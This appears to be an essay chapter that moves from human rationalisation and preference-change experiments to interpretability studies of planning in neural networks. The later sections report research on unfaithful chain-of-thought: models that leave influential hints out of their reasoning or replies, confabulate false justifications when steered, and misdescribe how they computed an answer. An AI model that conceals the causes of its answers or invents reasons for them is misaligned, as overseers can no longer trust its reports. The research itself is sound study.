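The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people often discover their attitudes by observing their own behaviour, much as they would work out someone else's. Vlaev (2018), in *Local Choices*, illustrates the theory with a 1959 experiment in which students did a boring task and then received either one dollar or 20 dollars to persuade others to do it. Those paid 20 dollars later liked the task less, and were less willing to repeat it, than those paid one dollar. On Bem's account, a student who has recommended a task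 for only one dollar concludes that it can't have been too bad.

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who ran the experiment, thought instead that students paid one dollar felt uncomfortable because what they had said conflicted with what they thought, and changed their attitude to remove the discomfort. Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. *When Rituals Fail* notes that recent attempts to replicate the effect cast doubt on it.

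Bem's original theory covered only what people think their attitudes are, not whether the attitudes themselves change. Cushman makes the stronger claim that people actually adopt the new beliefs and desires. For evidence he relies heavily on the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and rank them all again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down.

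Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Imagine that 100 people hastily rank a toaster seventh and a radio ninth. Seventy-five of them really prefer the toaster, and with more care would rank it sixth and the radio tenth. The other 25 really prefer the radio, and with more care would rank it sixth and the toaster tenth. They all choose the item they really prefer, then rank the items again more carefully.

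| People | They choose | Chosen item moves | Rejected item moves | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Toaster | From 7th to 6th | From 9th to 10th | 2 places |
| 25 | Radio | From 9th to 6th | From 7th to 10th | 6 places |

The average shift in favour of the chosen item is (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 6), or three places. The choices only showed which of the hasty rankings were most misleading. Chen and Risen found a shift in real experiments too, even when participants finished both rankings before choosing.

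Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's general theorem is wrong as stated, although part of it can be saved. The older experiments are still open to doubt, because the toaster example doesn't depend on the theorem.

A better experiment prevents the choice from revealing what people already like. Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that two nonsense words contained hidden information about two holiday destinations, and that picking a word would be an unconscious choice between them. The experimenters actually assigned the destinations at random. Participants had rated the two places equally, but afterwards they rated the one they thought they had chosen slightly higher. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, this happened only when they believed that they, and not a computer, had made the choice.

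*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of these methods, reports simulations in which the statistical problem disappears when choices don't reflect preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combines studies designed to avoid the problem and concludes that the effect is real.

The effect may still be small. Stafford points out that Sharot's participants changed their ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. The experiment with the boring task found a larger effect, 1.4 points on an 11-point scale, but each group had only 20 students. Dahl and Waltzer add that people who would be equally happy in Greece or Thailand make no serious mistake if they come to like one very slightly more.

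Dahl and Waltzer also argue that the reasons people give often do guide their judgements. In one of their studies, 81 per cent of participants said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of them said this was because he was not involved. In a second study, where the man had tried to kill the five, only 27 per cent said it would be wrong. According to Tierney and Uhlmann, studies that follow people over time likewise find that attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes.

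Cushman concedes that the usual laboratory effects are small, but argues that this is because the experiments are designed so that people have nothing to learn from their choices. A woman in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece, without knowing why, has more reason to ask what attracts her than someone who has clicked on a nonsense word. This plausibly explains the small effects, but it is not evidence of larger ones outside such experiments. Cushman also denies that rationalising and reasoning compete. He thinks a little rationalising could improve a lot of reasoning, just as a few hours of sleep can improve a whole day.

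### Keeping the wrong answer

Choice blindness experiments, in which a researcher secretly swaps what someone chose, provide another test. In a follow-up with photographs of faces, participants saw the same pairs again. They were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had handed it to them as their choice. They also rated these faces as more attractive when they saw each one by itself.

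Some of the shift could have a simpler explanation. People may miss a swap because they hardly preferred either face, in which case they might have changed their choice anyway. Not everyone shifts, either. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall report that some participants defend a choice they did not make but later return to their original one, while others accept the swap but say they have no idea why they chose as they did. They ask whether Cushman's theory would imply that the participants who give no reason are the irrational ones.

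Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked Swedish voters during an election campaign about issues that divided the left and right coalitions. They secretly changed the answers so that each voter appeared to support the opposite side, then asked the voters to explain the altered answers. The voters noticed at most 22 per cent of the changes. When they stated their voting intention again, 48 per cent were willing to consider switching coalition. The result doesn't show whether any of them switched or how long their openness lasted.

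In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) measured how long changes in attitude lasted. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers reversed some of the answers. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups' attitudes moved towards the false answers later in the session and were still closer to them a week later, but the shift was considerably larger in the group that gave arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

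The difference between the groups is the best evidence here that invented reasons have effects of their own. Both groups saw false answers, so a mistaken belief about what they had said can't explain why one shifted more. Extra time thinking about the issue might explain part of the difference. But the participants who gave arguments were arguing for a position they had not taken, and they moved towards it.

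### Living up to what you say

Some philosophers think people shape themselves in this way all the time, even when nobody has deceived them. Victoria McGeer argues that someone who says "I intend to" both reports a state she has found in herself and commits herself to making her statement true. If she tells her sister that she intends to write every month, her sister will expect letters and may ask for an explanation if none come. She can know what she intends without looking inside herself, because it is partly up to her whether she does what she said.

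In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that ascribing beliefs and intentions works as well as it does because people also teach, imitate and correct one another, which makes them easier to understand. This is close to the suggestion that rationalising makes people predictable, but Zawidzki attributes much of that predictability to the influence of other people.

J. David Velleman puts more weight on people's wish to understand what they are doing. At the start of *Practical Reflection* (1989), he asks you to imagine walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly realising that you don't know why. You would probably stop until you remembered. Velleman concludes that people tend to do what they can make sense of, and so act in ways that fit their own account of themselves. On his theory, an intention is a kind of belief about what you will do, and you help to make it true partly because you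 want to understand your own actions.

People don't always keep such commitments, as the intention-behaviour gap shows. The political experiments fit McGeer's view, since people who argue for a position may feel bound to stand by it, but the results also fit Bem's and Cushman's views. Researchers could test these views against each other by having some people argue in private and others in front of an audience. McGeer's view gives more reason than the other two to expect a larger shift with an audience.

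So we can't sort reasons into causes and afterthoughts without saying which action we mean. The woman's remark about bread can be an afterthought to one walk and a cause of the next. We could test this as we would test any inner cause, by changing the reason she gives and seeing whether her later behaviour changes. If it does, the result would also fit the tool view, because she would be using an explanation of her past behaviour to organise what she does next.

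This also makes it harder to test whether people know their own goals. If a woman says she likes walking to the baker's and then walks there every day, her statement may have been accurate, or she may have acted to fit it. To tell whether she knew her goal when she spoke, researchers have to compare what she said with what she had already done, as Morris and colleagues did in their studies of homes and films.

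## Do artificial neural networks plan before they act?

To find out whether a goal or plan affects what a person does, we would ideally change only that goal or plan and rerun the same situation. Nobody can do this with a person, and experiments on rats only come close. The drug that silenced the hippocampus affected the whole structure rather than a single plan, and rats remember from one trial to the next, so the same trial can't be run twice.

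Artificial neural networks are easier to study in this way. A network is a program made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Researchers can record all these numbers, called activations, change some of them, and run the network again from the same starting point.

Researchers use two main methods to look for planning. In probing, they train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the network's activations, such as whether the network will turn left three moves later. In steering, they change the activations, often by adding a pattern associated with a different outcome, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

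Probing alone doesn't show that the decoded state causes anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but writing them takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. The same doubt applies to the place-cell sequences in rats. Steering can also mislead, because a large enough change to a network's internal state can make it do things it would never do otherwise. Careful experiments therefore include random changes of a similar size for comparison.

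### A plan for pushing boxes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no separate part for predicting what a move would do. Earlier work had shown that it solves more puzzles when it has extra time before moving, as a planner would, but a network that relied on good rules of thumb might also improve with extra time. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and those sequences influence how it acts.

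They trained probes to predict two things about each square of the grid: the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the puzzle itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. So the plan looked more like a marked-up map than the numbered steps that STRIPS produced for its robot.

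The researchers could also watch the map form inside the network. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. If the player had to stand still for five moves first, the arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately. In some puzzles, the network started with a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. These replacements are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they come from selected examples.

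For the steering experiment, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route to the solution. The network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They did this for the player's own route in one set of puzzles and for a box's route in the other. The table gives the percentage of 200 puzzles that the network then solved by the long route.

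| Layer they changed | Player's route | Same, random patterns | Box's route | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, though results varied widely between patterns. Disruption alone may therefore explain some of the successes, but it can't easily explain a success rate of 99 per cent. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network had to complete it. In their examples, the arrows on the rest of the map also changed.

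This is better evidence for an inner plan than any we have from the rats' place cells. The plan exists before the moves, and the network revises it, since the arrows changed in puzzles where walls appeared or vanished during play. The result fits the inner-cause view and also a tool view that places the plan inside the agent. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that a plan is only a way of describing behaviour, because the researchers changed the network's moves by changing its plan.

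However, the network was convenient to study because its layers have the same layout as the grid, which makes a square-by-square plan easy to store and find. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second kind of network and in another game, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### A rhyme before the line

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model could improvise a rhyming couplet by starting the second line with anything plausible and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

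Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, has possible rhymes active before it writes a line of verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how it did this, they trained a second network to imitate the model in a more readable form and used it to find features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to go with one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

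Lindsey and colleagues could also inject an unrelated word, such as "green", and get a line that ended with it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that such injections worked in 70 per cent of cases on a sample of 25 poems, and that Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the other poems, or their method may have missed the plans.

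Later researchers distinguish forward planning from backward planning, and the carrot poem involved both. In forward planning, an early state represents a later word and helps to produce it. In backward planning, this state also influences the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" does both on a small scale, because it has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

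The second requirement excludes many cases where a model has a word ready early. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and may fail to write "Austin" later if researchers remove that representation. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so Hanna and Ameisen don't count this as planning. The rabbit poem is more convincing, because the model leads up to "rabbit" with "like a starving" and to "habit" with "a powerful".

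### Looking for the plan in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic doesn't publish the model. In 2026, several groups therefore looked for the same thing in open models, which anyone can download and inspect. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) covers the most models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) covers the largest ones, and Jacopin's paper (September 2026) covers only small ones. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training.

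| Study | Models | How they changed the state | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Added the average difference between two rhymes | New rhyme in nearly all models, with some preparation for it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Strengthened and weakened features | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
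| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Copied in the state from another poem | Rhyme often readable at the line break, but active there in one model |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Both of the last two methods | No plan found at the line break |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed the models in different places. Maar and colleagues mostly intervened at the last word of the first line. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they averaged the activations over many first lines of each kind, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

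But a model that improvises would respond in the same way. If it looks back at the end of the first line only when it needs a rhyme, then changing the information there will change the rhyme, even without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models work much like this. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry direct the model back to the first line, where it picks up the sound. The text it has already processed partly serves as a memory, as the screen may have done for Davies's programmers.

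An effect at the line break is stronger evidence of planning, because the break has no sound to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's probes could detect the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each family. They then replaced the activations at the break with those from a poem whose first line ended differently, for instance in "fear" instead of "fright". In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme 67 per cent of the time. In the other 13 models it did so at most 7 per cent of the time, although replacing the last word worked 42 to 90 per cent of the time in every model with at least three billion parameters. So in most of the models where the rhyme was detectable at the break, the activations there had almost no effect on which rhyme the model produced.

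Even in Gemma-3-27B, the state at the line break may be a copy of the last word's sound rather than a choice of word. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five small components that carry information from the last word to the break. Their percentages are rough because they used only five pairs of poems, but Maar and colleagues also found a clear effect at the break in this model and in the smaller Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B is larger than both but lacks such a state, so size alone can't explain which models have one.

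### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues gave one model the first line of a couplet, "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Its usual second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The line changes well before the rhyme, and "a golden" makes "light" a natural ending.

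To measure this kind of preparation, the researchers removed the last word from second lines the models had written, then asked the same model to complete each line without seeing the first. For example, they tested whether a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" would still write "trick". In all 23 models, the new ending had the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written while a model was being steered towards a rhyme led to that rhyme at a similar rate. When the researchers steered the models towards a different answer to a question, the models also changed "a" to "an", or the reverse, before writing the answer.

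Hanna and Ameisen got a less favourable result with Qwen-3. Their steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. But the changed words were no better as preparation, since a steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the words it had originally written.

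Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in their test, but Maar and colleagues removed it, which probably matters. When the first line is present, a model can get the rhyme from it even if the words in between don't help. Removing it leaves only those words to favour one ending over another, so Maar and colleagues' test can detect a much weaker influence. Together, the results suggest that the words of the second line often favour its rhyme, but that these models seldom construct the whole line to reach it. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in larger models that prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

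The researchers found clearer evidence of planning one or two words ahead. Only the largest of their five models, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where the coming noun required it, and the smallest always wrote "a". When they removed the features for the coming noun, models that had been right did worse on "an". When they made these features five times as strong, models that had been wrong often improved. Perhaps models learn this kind of planning first because "a" and "an" are so common, and mistakes with them are heavily penalised in training.

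### What the small models did instead

Jacopin's experiment shows that a strong intervention at the line break can change the next line without changing its rhyme. He injected features for words such as "around" at the break and let the models write the next line. In one version with a small Gemma model, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. But the line typically still ended in a word that fitted the poem's original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out". If Jacopin had counted only whether the injection changed the line, he might have mistaken this for evidence of planning.

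In case he had chosen the wrong features, he also replaced the model's whole state at the line break with the state from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the previous line. The next line then rhymed with the other poem's word in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected an effect of about 1.4 per cent, but it used only one model, with about two billion parameters.

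Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far the finding about Claude generalises. He considers three explanations: planning may need a larger model, the plan may exist in a form his features missed, or the small models may improvise. Copying the whole state makes the second less likely, at least for a plan at the line break. The result is compatible with Maar and colleagues' claim that planning begins at one billion parameters, because they changed the last word in small models and count slight preparation for the rhyme as planning.

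These studies give only indirect evidence about the most capable models of late 2026. None of them examined one, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku is now old and fairly small. Signs of planning generally get stronger with model size, which is a reason to expect more planning in larger models, but the Llama result suggests that it may not take the same form. Training may also matter. Models first learn by predicting the next token of text written by others, so if they wrongly choose "a", the training text supplies the correct "an" and they continue from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on the results of their own output have more reason to learn to plan, because they have to continue from their own bad choices. Frontier models also write out plans as text before they answer, and may then have less need of a hidden plan.

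### A model of the world without a plan

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, some of them requiring many steps, must contain a model of its environment, and that others can recover this model from the agent's choices. This sets a limit on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal in the 1990s that the world is its own best model, so that an agent could behave intelligently by responding to what it perceives, much as Pengi does.

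Here a model means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, that there are at least two possible actions, and that the probabilities don't change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole situation and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The agent can take on goals that consist of up to n smaller goals in order, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

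The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with an unknown probability. The robot succeeds if it goes left first and the door then opens at most k times in 100 attempts, or if it goes right first and the door then opens more than k times. A competent robot will choose whichever direction is more likely to succeed. If it goes right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, we can infer that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. We learn this from the robot's first steps, without pushing the door or looking inside the robot.

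If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), this comes to 0.065. If the agent need only succeed half as often, the figure rises to 0.092. Longer goals lower it again, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its limited success extends to long enough goals. Richens and colleagues tested this in a made-up environment of 20 situations and recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

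The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it always chooses as well as possible. The theorem doesn't cover Pengi either, because Pengi plays one game and nobody can assign it new goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the situation or choose partly at random, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough.

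Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the agent has a model of the world, not that it uses the model to plan. In STRIPS, the descriptions of what each action requires and changes were a model of the world, and the three steps for fetching the box were a plan. An agent can have such a model without making a plan.

An agent could satisfy the theorem without ever predicting what the door will do. Like a version of Block's machine, it could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best one for every goal and every history of events. We could still recover from its choices the chance that the door opens. To find out whether a real network uses its model to choose actions, researchers have to change the model inside it and see whether its choices change, much as Bush and colleagues did with the arrows.

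## Do the reasons that AI models give match what drove their answers?

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. This text may not record how the model reached its answer, even though it looks as if it does. Some models internally represent a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it, and an answer could also be settled before the model writes the reasoning that appears to support it. If so, and if the reasoning has no effect on the answer, the reasoning is a rationalisation.

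A model that can't multiply two large numbers in one go needs the intermediate results it writes down, much as a person needs paper, so the text helps to produce the answer. But reasoning that a model needs can still leave out something else that influenced its answer. Suppose a question comes with a note that a professor favours answer B. The model might write out its work on the problem and choose B partly because of the note, without mentioning the note.

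An early test for rationalisation, used by Lanham and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), was to stop a model's reasoning after each sentence and see what it would answer at that point. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence, the later ones probably don't contribute to it. They add that reasoning written after a decision can still be accurate, since a model that has already settled on an answer might then list the factors that decided it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning that doesn't affect the answer and reasoning that misleads tend to occur in different cases. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they strongly favoured it from the start, but misleading reasoning was more common when they had only a weak preference.

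### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read a model's answer before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five small open models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some clues.

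For each model and task, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no". They used the difference as a probe. The more closely the activations for a new question point in this direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". The table gives the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, where guessing would give 0.5. It also shows what happened when the researchers replaced the reasoning in 50 correct answers per model and task. The ranges cover the five models.

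| Task | Probe | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answers that changed when misleading reasoning replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms and social questions, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly in advance, and the models seldom needed the reasoning. The probe did worst on logic puzzles, which suggests that the models hadn't yet worked out the answer, but they usually still got the puzzles right without the reasoning. They may have solved them at the moment they had to reply, so a model that can do without its reasoning hasn't necessarily decided beforehand. Misleading reasoning also overturned more than half of the correct answers about anachronisms, so even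 an early answer wasn't final.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to their activations as they wrote. This often flipped the answer, though how often depended on the strength of the steering, the model and the task. The probe's direction always flipped more answers than random directions of the same size. Strong steering in random directions flipped about half the answers, as we would expect if it left the model guessing between two options. The difference between the probe's direction and random ones was clearest in the two largest models.

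In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a language model acting as judge classified the reasoning as follows:

| Reasoning after steering | Number |
|---|---|
| False claims that support the new answer | 47 |
| True claims that don't support it | 40 |
| False claims that don't support it either | 108 |
| Sound reasoning (presumably a mistake by the judge) | 5 |

When the judge reclassified the same sample, it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time. In one case of the first kind, a model was steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, and it wrote that he is a basketball player. In a case of the second kind, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were.

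Cox and colleagues call the first kind confabulation. The claim about Messi doesn't describe how the model decided, but like the split-brain patient's explanation about the chicken shed, it justifies a response that had another cause. The claim could also have contributed to the answer, if steering changed the model's reasoning and that reasoning then changed its conclusion. This is less likely in the limes example, because nothing the model wrote there supported its conclusion.

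The steering continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have worked partly by making the word "yes" or "no" more likely. Cox and colleagues suggest that future experiments stop steering before the final answer. Their evidence that the answer can often be read in advance is therefore stronger than their evidence that an early decision controls what follows.

They also tried GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe worked well only for anachronisms, and even there steering had hardly more effect than a random push. Perhaps training that rewards correct answers makes a model depend more on the reasoning it writes. This is only one model, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models rationalise as much as these small ones.

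### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers have mostly tested reasoning models by adding something that could influence the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

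Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open models, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to that answer after reading the hint in 10,276 cases, and they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate of acknowledgement depended on the kind of hint.

| What the hint said | Cases where the model acknowledged it |
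|---|---|
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, acknowledged the hints most often, at 89.9 per cent, and Seed-1.6-Flash least often, at 39.7 per cent. Model size made little difference. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledging one was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 mentioned such cues 59 per cent of the time, while ordinary models rarely did. These three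 results for R1 differ too much for any one of them to be taken as a measure of how honest its reasoning is.

Anyone reading only the final reply will miss most of these influences. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. Some models may do this, but a short reply written to support an answer would often leave out the hint anyway.

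A planted hint is an artificial influence, like a swapped photograph. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked pairs of questions with opposite answers. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, once reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. One argument it gave was that places so far apart can't meaningfully be south of each other.

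They tested 4,834 pairs and counted a pair only if the model's accuracy differed greatly between the two questions and the difference fitted a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04 per cent, or two pairs.

Rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls, which could produce the same pattern without any rationalising. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, because models sometimes kept their facts for one version and altered them for the other, and because the models' internal states partly revealed the leaning before the reasoning began. They accept that they haven't established the direction of causation. The low rates don't show that rationalisation is rare, because a model that settled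 on correct answers first and then justified them would pass this test.

### Is an incomplete account a false one?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue from such findings in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it in some other way. They say a good explanation has steps that matter to the answer, an answer that depends on those steps, and no important cause missing. They also require sound reasoning, but apply this requirement less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly.

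Barez and colleagues doubt that a chain of thought can reliably meet these conditions, because a network computes many things at once and the text can follow only one line of reasoning. One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when the researchers asked how, it described adding the digits and carrying. Barez and colleagues also estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought depend on the text being an accurate account of what the model does.

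Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the best reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that hint experiments wrongly treat incomplete explanations as made up. Working mainly with three small models, they first reproduced the earlier pattern, in that at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts left out a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced those texts with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many of their comparisons, and 60 per cent in one. So some of the texts helped to produce the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

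Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through text that doesn't mention the hint. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is B might lead a model to look harder for arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B. The model's reasoning would be biased, but it would not have made up its reasons after choosing the answer.

Their other argument is weaker. They let the models try again many times and found that the chance of at least one text mentioning the professor rose steeply, to nearly 90 per cent after 16 attempts for one model. They take this as a sign that single texts are merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13 per cent of attempts will do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89 per cent of the time, since

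1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89

A reader of one text would still usually learn nothing about the professor. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual marks.

Barez and colleagues ask a model to write down only the important causes of its answer, not every calculation, and a hint that changes the answer is surely an important cause. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the text a rationalisation. But the omitted cause may be the one that matters most to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

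A model's explanation can even omit text that drove its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as a decision to avoid mentioning Lincoln. The models' answers changed accordingly, but with the most extreme thoughts, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence in only 5.1 per cent of cases and a large Qwen model in 17.9 per cent. With more plausible thoughts, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 35.3 per cent.

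### Asking a model what it cares about

These experiments mostly test whether a model mentions an influence on its answer without being asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about influences directly, in an experiment much like Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes.

Researchers invented 100 characters and gave each one a kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each kind of option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. When tested on new choices, both models had largely picked up the intended preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

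| Correlation between reported weights and those the models used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the models already had, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

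The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and they had no earlier choices to infer them from. The practice examples gave the right weights only for characters who weren't in the test. Practice also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them. Afterwards, their accuracy was close to that of the people choosing homes.

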